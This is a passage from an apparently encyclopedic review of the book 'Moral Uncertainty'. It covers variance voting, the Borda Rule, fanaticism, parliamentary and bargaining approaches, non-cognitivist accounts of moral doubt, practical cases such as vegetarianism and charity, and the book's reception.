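B is nearly the best option on both theories, but the Borda Rule produces a three-way tie. Averaging the raw scores puts C slightly ahead, but only because the second theory's scores are larger, and their unit is arbitrary. The standard deviation is about 4.5 for the first theory's scores and 45 for the second's. Variance voting divides each theory's scores by their standard deviation, which gives the two theories equal variance and makes B the clear winner.

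Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which matches theories at their best and worst options, also picks B here. Sepielli objects that this is arbitrary, since we could just as well match them at their best and average options. Lockhart defends the rule as a principle of fair competition between theories. MacAskill and colleagues agree that equally likely theories should have "equal say", meaning the same influence across a wide variety of decisions, but only if their stakes can't be compared. If they can, a theory on which little is at stake should have little influence.

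They argue that Lockhart's rule fails to give theories equal say. Suppose Sophie has 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism on which value is bounded. The best possible act saves 10 billion lives, and the worst forces 10 billion people to live in agony. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which lying is as wrong as anything can be. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. If both theories have the same range, lying is as bad on the absolutist theory as condemning 10 billion people to agony is on the utilitarian one. So she mustn't lie, and this would be true even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%. Matching variances instead makes absolutism much less influential, because nearly all acts are at the top or bottom of the absolutist scale, which makes its variance large for its range, whereas most acts are near the middle of the utilitarian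 scale.

MacAskill and colleagues give two general arguments for equalising variance, based on proofs by Cotton-Barratt. The first starts from a theory that scores all options equally and so can't affect any decision. If there are two options, you can plot each theory as a point, with its two scores as coordinates. The theories that can't affect decisions lie on the diagonal, and a theory's influence is its distance from that line. This distance is proportional to the standard deviation of the theory's scores, and the same holds for any finite number of options. But the argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line, and other measures would equalise something other than variance.

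MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer the second argument, which adapts the idea of voting power. Suppose you have no idea how your credence will be divided among theories. A tiny increase in your credence in one theory will tend to improve your decisions by that theory's standards. Theories have equal say if the expected improvement is the same for each, measured on the same rescaled scores you use to decide, and this happens only when those scores have equal variance for every theory.

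### Which options count

Both rules give results that depend on how you count options. Suppose Sophie can stop a runaway train from killing five people by flicking a switch, which would kill one person, or by pushing a large man in front of it. She has credence 0.4 in utilitarianism and 0.3 in each of two Kantian theories. Flicking the switch gets 50 points, doing nothing 40 and pushing the man −90. But if she can flick the switch either left or right, with the same result, doing nothing rises to 60 points while each way of flicking the switch gets 50, so she should now let the five die.

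The book's solution is a *measure*, which gives each option a size so that the sizes add up to 1. If the three original options each have size 1/3, left and right get 1/6 each, and the totals stay the same. A measure also lets the rules handle infinitely many options and many theories on which value has no upper limit.

The source of the sizes is less clear. Gustafsson reports Marcus Pivato's complaint that the book gives no independent reason for adopting a measure. In a companion paper, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord base it on your prior credences, but Gustafsson finds it implausible that what you should do now depends on credences you had in the past. He adds that a measure solves the problem only when one option divides into two, because a second switch added beside the first has its own size and can still change the result. Tarsney also doubts that any natural measure would make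 the Borda Rule insensitive to irrelevant facts about the situation.

You also have to choose between comparing only the available options (the Narrow approach) and all conceivable ones (the Broad approach). MacAskill and colleagues tentatively choose Narrow, partly because nobody could work out where an option ranks among all conceivable options. Under Narrow, however, removing an option can change which of the others is best. For example, if applicant A withdraws, Jason should hire B instead of C. They admit that a reader who finds this unacceptable could reasonably choose Broad.

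The book's example of Sophie and the murderer works against only the Broad version of Lockhart's rule. If you compare just lying and not lying, Lockhart's rule, the Borda Rule and variance voting all let Sophie follow utilitarianism. When there are only two theories and they disagree about two options, all three rules follow the more likely theory, however much is at stake. The book rejects My Favourite Theory because of this same problem.

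Gustafsson's main objection relies on this. Suppose you are evenly split between two theories. A new paper is about to raise your credence in one of them to 0.6, but you don't know which. You will then choose between an act that scores 5 on the theory the paper supports and 1 on the other, and an act that scores 4 on both. Under the Narrow rules, you should choose the first act whichever theory the paper supports. But if either theory is true, there is a 0.6 chance that the paper supports it, so on that theory the plan is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. Always choosing the second act is worth 4. So you know in advance that your plan is worse on both theories than another you could have followed. Gustafsson gets the same result in a second example, where the stakes don't depend on what the paper says.

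Averaging avoids this problem if you keep the same exchange rate between theories throughout, even an arbitrary one. Gustafsson therefore thinks MEC may be the best approach after all. Broad variance voting would also keep the rate constant, but only by using the disputed measure. The book relies on Arif Ahmed's work on cyclical preferences to answer a related worry, that Narrow rules are vulnerable to value pumps. Gustafsson thinks this defence fails if agents reason backwards from their later choices even a little, and his new examples don't require cyclical preferences anyway.

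### Mixing kinds of theory

Most people will have credence in theories of several kinds. Averaging the comparable theories first and then combining the result with the rest can go wrong. Suppose you have credence 4/9 in an ordinal theory that ranks A above B and B above C. You also have credence in two theories that are comparable with each other, with 2/9 in one that scores A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0, and 3/9 in one that scores them at 0, 10 and 20. Averaging these two by credence gives 8, 10 and 12, so together they favour C, which wins with a weight of 5/9. But if you lose all your credence in the 2/9 theory, the ordinal theory outweighs the remaining one by 4/7 to 3/7, and A wins, even though the theory you gave up favoured A.

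MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord "very tentatively" endorse a one-step procedure. You give each ordinal theory its Borda Scores, rescale these to have the same variance as each incomparable theory and each group of comparable theories, and then average. In the example, A wins both before and after the change. Tarsney showed them that a similar reversal can still happen if you are also uncertain about ordinary facts. They respond by averaging over moral and factual possibilities together, which overrides any moral theory that handles risk differently. Tarsney's *Vive la différence?* (2020) instead defends a procedure with several stages.

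### Fanatical theories and gaps in value

*Fanaticism* is the problem that a theory with tiny credence can dominate a decision because its stakes are enormous. For example, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and has 1% credence in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC) seems to forbid the lie. Ross suggested either accepting this result or having no more than an infinitesimal credence in such theories. MacAskill and colleagues reject both responses. They think it would be overconfident to have so little credence in a view that Kant may have held. Accepting the result doesn't work either, because Doug should also have some credence in a theory on which *not* saving the lives is infinitely wrong. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some chance of being infinitely wrong, so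 its expected value is undefined.

Their main response is that the same problem arises with factual uncertainty, since you should have some credence that going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They think nobody has a fully satisfactory solution, but that any solution will probably work for moral uncertainty too. This defends the analogy between the two kinds of uncertainty but leaves Doug without a way to decide.

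They also suggest that absolutism might be a merely ordinal theory, in which case the Borda Rule limits its influence. Alternatively, Doug could treat lying as equally wrong on both theories, instead of treating saving a life as equally good on both. Saving lives is then infinitely more important on utilitarianism than on absolutism. They find this comparison less natural, but on their figures Doug should lie if his credence in this version of utilitarianism is at least 1/99 of his credence in absolutism. However, the comparison also introduces a second theory with infinite stakes, which could dominate his other decisions. They concede in a footnote that it may not fit the book's own account of a common scale.

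Theories on which some options are incomparable raise a different problem. If a theory leaves only a few gaps in its ranking of options, you can consider every consistent way of filling them in and prefer an option that ranks best on all of them. But suppose you have 0.01% credence in a theory on which one person's welfare can never be weighed against another's, and are otherwise certain of utilitarianism. You can save a hundred lives or prevent someone else's headache. One way of filling in the gaps makes preventing the headache worth a trillion units, which outweighs everything else even at 0.01% credence. Saving the hundred therefore doesn't rank best on every way of filling in the gaps, so you can't conclude that you should do it.

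MacAskill and colleagues respond that if a theory allows no comparisons between people, we have no reason to treat it as comparable with utilitarianism. Under variance voting, even the least favourable way of filling in the gaps gives saving the hundred about 0.9999 and preventing the headache about 0.0001. This is a good answer, but it relies on comparing only the available options, which leads to Gustafsson's problem.

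### Parliaments and bargains

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops an idea of Nick Bostrom's. You imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain in the belief that each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This belief gives even a large majority a reason to compromise.

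In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most likely, with credence 0.4, requires the pie, while the linguine has the highest chance of being permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. But they have to guess how the negotiations would go, and a different guess could change the answer.

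Extreme theories can't dominate the parliament, because their power depends only on credence. However, Newberry and Ord admit that its decisions can form a cycle, as with Jason's three applicants, and that taking decisions one at a time can lead to a sequence of choices that every theory ranks below some other sequence. Considering all of life's decisions at once would solve this, but it would be far too complicated. They say that problems like these push people towards MEC, and they connect them to the choice between Narrow and Broad rules. Ord, who co-wrote the book, comes close to conceding Gustafsson's point here.

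Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula from bargaining theory. If theory *i* has credence *pᵢ* and scores an option *uᵢ*, and *dᵢ* is its score if no agreement is reached, you choose the option that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Changing a theory's unit multiplies every option's total by the same amount, so you don't need to compare units. Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference either, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent.

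In one of their examples, option A scores 1 on the first theory and 0 on the second, B scores 0.7 on both, and C scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. The disagreement point is zero for both theories, and you can also choose a lottery between options. If your credence in the first theory is between 0.3 and 0.7, the formula selects B, as does MEC if you treat the two scales as equal. At a credence of 0.9, MEC selects A, while the formula selects a lottery with a 2/3 chance of A and a 1/3 chance of B. If A and C were the only options, the formula would give A a 90% chance and C a 10% chance, which is a strange way to make a serious moral decision.

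The formula also needs a disagreement point, but it isn't obvious what would count as disagreement between moral theories. The candidates Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider are each theory's worst available score, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and doing nothing. As with the parliament, the outcome can depend on whether you settle decisions separately or together. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the approach inferior to at least one version of MEC. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open whether it is better or worse than a version of MEC that uses a structural method to compare theories.

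## What follows for metaethics and conduct, and how the book was received

The book's rules for decisions under moral uncertainty all require degrees of belief in moral theories. This fits the view of *cognitivists*, who think moral judgements are beliefs. *Non-cognitivists* think moral judgements are attitudes more like desires, which makes it hard to explain what it would mean to be 40% sure that lying is wrong.

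### Doubt without belief

Michael Smith raised this problem in 2002, and Makins's *Attitudinal Ambivalence* (2021) illustrates it with two judgements. You may be equally confident that lying and torturing an innocent person are wrong, yet think torture much worse. Cognitivists can explain this because the strength of a belief can vary separately from the gravity of the wrong it is about. But a desire not to lie has only one strength at a time, so if that strength measures how wrong you think lying is, it can't also measure how sure you are. Desires also vary in stability, but stability isn't the same as certainty, since someone whose moral opinions change with the newspaper she reads may be certain of each opinion while she holds it.

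MacAskill and colleagues examine several attempts to solve the problem, including one that uses desires about desires. On this view, the strength of Mary's desire to keep her promises shows how much she thinks promises matter, and the strength of her desire to *have* that desire shows how sure she is. They object that you could just as well swap the two roles, and that certainty has a maximum while desire doesn't seem to. Also, if a demon will hurt your family unless you want to keep your promises, you will badly want to have that desire without being any surer that keeping promises is right.

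Other attempts combine a desire with a belief. A utilitarian who judges vegetarianism right might approve of whatever maximises happiness and believe, more or less strongly, that vegetarianism does. This covers only factual doubt, since she could be sure about the effects of vegetarianism and still wonder whether happiness is what matters. James Lenman's version has the same problem. He thinks that when you wonder whether an act is wrong, you are wondering whether an improved version of yourself would disapprove of it. He has to describe that improved self in non-moral terms, such as "fully informed", and you can always doubt whether a fully informed person's disapproval makes an act wrong.

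Michael Ridge tried to close the gap by making moral certainty depend partly on how strongly you want to do what your ideal adviser would approve of, compared with your other desires. On this account, falling in love would make you less sure of all your moral judgements, because it strengthens some of those other desires. If Ridge used the absolute strength of the desire instead, depression would destroy moral certainty, because it weakens every desire.

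Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, replaces the belief with an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls *being for*. On this view, to think murder wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Someone who is sure that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming tax evaders a little. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a grave wrong is weakly for blaming people a lot for it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that a utilitarian could be certain that murder is wrong but not be for blaming murderers, because she thinks blame does no good. This objection seems decisive against the simple version of the proposal.

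They also object to how Sepielli sets the maximum. You are certain that breaking a promise is either wrong or not wrong, so on his account you are for *blaming or not blaming* with full strength. If you are slightly unsure that promise-breaking is wrong, you are then more strongly for *blaming or not blaming* than for *blaming*, and so you apparently prefer it. It is hard to see what that preference could lead you to do.

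The debate extends beyond the book. John Eriksson and Ragnar Francén Olinder suggested in 2016 that some moral doubt is like hesitating over whether a vague word applies to a borderline case. In *Non-Cognitivism and Fundamental Moral Certitude* (2017), Bykvist and Olson reply that this account has the same problem as earlier ones, and that a second proposal by Eriksson and Francén Olinder has unacceptable implications.

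Ridge came to accept the objections to his own view and now explains certainty in terms of betting behaviour. If you believed that liars will be punished after death if lying is wrong, telling a lie would be a bet that lying isn't wrong, and the severity of the punishment you would risk shows how sure you are. Ridge thinks a non-cognitivist can give this account as easily as anyone else. Bykvist, Björkholm and Olson (2020), in *Quasi-realism and normative certitude*, disagree, arguing that the account has severe difficulties that cognitivists avoid. One difficulty, which Ridge acknowledges, is that coming to believe in such punishments might also change your confidence that lying is wrong. He replies that any account of credence based on betting has this problem, which is fair, but cognitivists don't have to base theirs on betting.

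Makins instead denies that desires have only one strength at a time. In 1972 the psychologist K. J. Kaplan proposed measuring the positive and negative parts of an attitude separately, which distinguishes people who feel strongly both ways from people who hardly care. Makins thinks moral doubt is this kind of ambivalence. But people can be ambivalent about something they are sure of. You might be certain that you should break a promise to save a life and still feel strongly pulled towards keeping it.

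MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether some non-cognitivist account could work. Their own rules are fairly safe either way, because the non-cognitivists they discuss accept, and want to explain, that people have fundamental moral doubts. If every explanation fails, that is a reason to reject non-cognitivism. If one succeeds, the rules still apply as long as whatever replaces credence behaves like a probability. Ambivalence may not behave like one, and Makins says that deciding under it is a new problem.

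### Does moral risk settle practical questions?

Most people agree that you shouldn't speed round a blind corner to save a minute, even if there is probably nobody there. Several philosophers have applied the same reasoning to moral risk. Harry thinks animals probably don't matter morally, but if they do, eating meat is a grave wrong, and he would enjoy a vegetarian dinner only a little less. Isobel is twenty weeks pregnant and thinks it unlikely that a fetus of that age has a right to life. Having the child and giving it up for adoption would be a much greater sacrifice than Harry's, but the possible wrong is also much greater. So it seems that Harry should order the vegetarian meal and Isobel should not have an abortion, unless they are extremely confident that the alternative isn't wrong. Lockhart concluded that much of the philosophical debate about abortion is unnecessary for making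 decisions.

The same argument seems to apply to charity. Peter Singer argued in 1972 that people in rich countries who don't give much of their money to the very poor do something as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Many readers reject his argument, but few are certain it fails, and everyone agrees that giving is at least permissible. If giving carries no moral risk, any credence in Singer's view makes giving the appropriate choice. Critics take this as a reason to reject MEC (maximise expected choiceworthiness), because it asks too much of people.

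MacAskill and colleagues reply that this counts the same consideration twice. If Singer's conclusion is too demanding to be plausible, you should already have lowered your credence in it. They also argue that giving carries some risk. If Singer is wrong, you have some reason to spend the money on yourself, so giving it away is a small mistake.

They then estimate how the two mistakes compare. It cost about $3,200 to save a child's life through an effective charity when they wrote. Common-sense morality says that you must save a drowning child in front of you at that price, and they think you must still pay if it buys only a one-in-ten chance of saving the child. That makes the stakes at least ten times higher if Singer is right than if he is wrong. At a one-in-a-hundred chance the intuition becomes shaky, so the stakes may be less than a hundred times higher. If they are *s* times higher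 and your credence in Singer's view is *p*, MEC tells you to give when

p × s > 1 − p

*p* has to be above 1/11 (about 9%) if *s* = 10, and above 1/101 (about 1%) if *s* = 100. The book rounds these thresholds to 10% and 1%. So someone with credence above 10% should give, and someone with credence below 1% may be able to keep the money. In between, the answer depends on which ratio is right.

This shows that MEC doesn't demand sacrifices from everyone who admits that Singer might be right, but it is still very demanding for people who find his argument fairly plausible. At a credence of 20%, you should give the first $3,200, and the same calculation then applies to the next $3,200, until you are so poor that giving more would be a much greater sacrifice. A defender can say that MEC is this demanding for these people because of what they believe about Singer's argument.

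### Why the simple arguments move too fast

MacAskill and colleagues also argue that morally uncertain people should favour their family and friends slightly, even if they are fairly sure that everyone counts equally, because some plausible views give family and friends extra weight and hardly any give them less weight than strangers. They argue in the same way for giving some priority to people who are badly off, for caring more about relieving suffering than about adding happiness, and for valuing knowledge, art and nature for their own sake.

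In population ethics, the *total view* counts adding any life worth living as good, while a *critical-level view* counts it as good only if the life is above some higher level of welfare. If you give equal credence to the total view and a critical-level view with a level of 10, and both measure welfare on the same scale, adding a life at level *w* has an expected value of 0.5*w* + 0.5(*w* − 10) = *w* − 5, so you should act as if the critical level were 5.

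This complicates Harry's choice. Buying meat leads farmers to raise more animals, and some of them, such as cows and sheep, may have lives above his critical level. On a total utilitarian view, it could be wrong for him *not* to buy their meat. MacAskill and colleagues think the argument against eating factory-farmed chickens is basically right, but it depends on the claim that these birds' lives are not worth living, which is partly a moral judgement.

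A vegetarian diet also has an opportunity cost. If it costs $1.53 a week more than eating whatever is cheapest, the difference over forty years is about $3,200, enough to save a child. Harry should therefore consider a third option, eating the cheapest food and donating the savings. This argument doesn't excuse people who eat meat and keep the money. If there is a duty to donate, they are in the wrong whether or not animals matter.

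Isobel, too, might do wrong whether or not she has the abortion. She should have some credence in views on which having a child is wrong because the world is overpopulated, because of the environmental damage, or because the bad in any life outweighs the good. The time and money she would spend on pregnancy and birth could also help people in extreme poverty. But other views count against the abortion because they hold that creating a happy person is good.

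The result can also depend on how you compare theories. Suppose that on ordinary morality a unit of human welfare is worth 10,000 times a unit of animal welfare, and Harry suspects that the two are worth the same. Either animals matter much more than he thought, or humans matter much less. With the book's illustrative figures for how much he enjoys each meal and how much harm eating chicken does, the scores are:

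| Option | Ordinary morality | Equal, because animals matter more | Equal, because humans matter less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat chicken | 99 | −9,900 | −0.99 |
| Eat vegetarian | 10 | 10 | 0.001 |

If Harry divides his credence between ordinary morality and the view that animals matter more, he should eat vegetarian once his credence in the second view passes 0.9%. If the second view is instead that humans matter less, the threshold is 98.9%.

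MacAskill and colleagues conclude that Harry has to decide how likely each comparison is before he can draw any conclusion from the argument. But he doesn't have to be very precise. With just 1% credence in the view that animals matter more, he should eat vegetarian however he divides the other 99%. In a footnote they find this kind of reply somewhat plausible, but worry that relying on a very small credence in a high-stakes view could be fanatical. One per cent hardly seems that small, so on these figures the choice of comparison weakens the argument for vegetarianism less than they suggest. Harry's other options and the possible benefits of raising happy animals are more serious complications.

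A similar comparison matters to Isobel. *Moral Uncertainty* supposes that, under ordinary morality, killing is 1,000 times as bad as letting die. Isobel might suspect that the two are equally bad because letting die is much worse than she thought. The largest moral consideration in her choice may then be the people she could save with the resources a child would take. If she instead suspects that they are equally bad because killing is much less bad than she thought, her decision hardly changes.

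All these examples assume that the theories are comparable and that fanaticism isn't a problem. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord make these assumptions to keep the discussion manageable, but as a result they never apply the Borda Rule or variance voting to a live moral issue.

### Paying to find out

If moral uncertainty is like factual uncertainty, spending resources to reduce it can be worthwhile. The value of information is the expected value of choosing after you learn it, minus the expected value of choosing now. This value is zero if you would make the same choice whatever you learned.

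In the book's main example, the head of a foundation has $10 million to give away. Bed nets would provide one year of healthy life for every $100, or 100,000 years in all. A campaign against battery cages would move 3,800 hens out of cages for every $100, or 380 million in all. She is 99% sure that moving hens out of cages has no value, and has 1% credence that each hen moved counts for a hundredth of a healthy human year. The campaign's expected value is therefore 380 million × 0.01 × 0.01 = 38,000 years, so she should choose the nets.

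If she learned for certain that hens matter, the campaign would be worth 3.8 million years, 3.7 million more than the nets. She has a 1% chance of learning this, so the answer is worth 37,000 years to her in expectation. At $100 a year, she should be willing to pay up to $3.7 million for it on top of the grant. If the money had to come out of the $10 million, she should be willing to spend about $2.7 million of it.

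Nobody can buy moral certainty, so MacAskill and colleagues also suppose that she studies the philosophical literature and sees which side most philosophers favour. She will switch to the hens only if her credence that they matter rises above about 2.6%. How much she should pay depends on how reliable she thinks philosophers are:

| How often the majority is right | Her credence if it favours the hens | Value of finding out |
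|---|---|---|
| Always | 100% | $3.7 million |
| 90% | 8.3% | $2.3 million |
| 75% | 2.9% | $0.3 million |
| 70% | 2.3% | Nothing |

In another example, a student is choosing between a career in law that would help her family and charity work that would save strangers. She should be willing to spend over sixteen of her forty working years studying ethics if that would give her the right answer. MacAskill and colleagues stress that this is an upper limit, and that a few years of study might teach her most of what she needs.

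The arithmetic is sound, but the table shows how much depends on the reliability of moral inquiry. Informed people disagree about morality, which supports the book's case for moral uncertainty but is also a reason to doubt that their majority is right 90% of the time. MacAskill and colleagues suggest estimating the value of further study from how often it has changed your mind for good reasons, but you must then judge which reasons were good.

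MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that moral research is among the most important priorities of our time, and they estimate that the world spends less than 0.05% of its income on it. They cite Locke, Mill, Marx and Singer as evidence that moral philosophy can make a difference. These examples show that philosophers can be influential, but not that their views are right.

### Reviews and effective altruism

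Reviewers disagreed about who the book is for. Jiwon Kim (2021), writing in *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, calls it an important contribution but warns that its technicalities and dense arguments may not suit readers looking for an introduction. Rosenqvist calls it clearly written and an "excellent introduction", although he recommends it especially to moral philosophers. Kim is right about general readers, who would struggle with the chapters on voting and variance.

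Kim also worries about leaving moral decisions to a formal procedure in which we may have little confidence. This worry is close to the regress problem, and the book's weak answer to that problem gives Kim some support. Rosenqvist accepts MEC and asks only whether the book needed to extend it to theories that just rank options. Gustafsson reports a still narrower objection from Marcus Pivato (2021), about the sizes that the book assigns to options.

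Rosenqvist found the chapter on practical ethics convincing and the one on moral information "eye-opening". But the practical ethics chapter's criticism applies to his own opening example. His neighbours wanted to kill some friendly rats, and he supposes that they were 99.9% certain that rats have no moral standing. He compares killing a rat with putting out bait that has a 0.1% chance of killing a child. The comparison works only if a rat with moral standing would matter as much as a child, and his neighbours could reject that while still thinking that rats might matter a little.

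The book also found readers in effective altruism, a movement MacAskill and Ord helped start that tries to work out how to do the most good. The announcement on the movement's forum, *New book*, described *Moral Uncertainty* as an academic work likely to interest philosophers, psychologists and economists. Fin Moorhouse called it "Not a beach read" on Goodreads, but in *Review and Summary of 'Moral Uncertainty'* (2020) he praised it as an excellent book with significant practical implications for effective altruists.

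When Moorhouse posted his review on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning, one commenter objected that the whole approach encourages people to divide their credence among neat theories, such as 30% for total utilitarianism and 20% for negative utilitarianism, and to give none to the messier values they actually live by. Moorhouse answered that you can also have credence in a messy folk morality. That is true, but the book's examples do mostly use neat theories, and it is hard to score every option on a morality that nobody has written down. Another commenter, responding to the chapter on moral information, argued that effective altruists could reasonably spend all their money on finding out what matters, because they control less than 1% of philanthropic spending and other donors explore too little.

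The book's ideas have also spread in more practical forms. Benjamin Todd (2021) recommended the book in an article on moral uncertainty for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that he and MacAskill founded. *Moral Uncertainty Tool* (2021) turns the book's decision rules into software, and its creator warns that both the tool and its summary may contain mistakes. Recommending the book or coding its rules is different from using those rules to make a decision.

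The book's closest link to real decisions is the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that advised the foundation Good Ventures. MacAskill and colleagues say the credences in their example of nets and hens could have been a very simplified version of what the project's leaders once thought. They also praise Open Philanthropy as a rare funder that seriously investigates which causes matter most. But the posts they cite on how it divides money between worldviews date from 2016 and 2018, so its approach predates the book.
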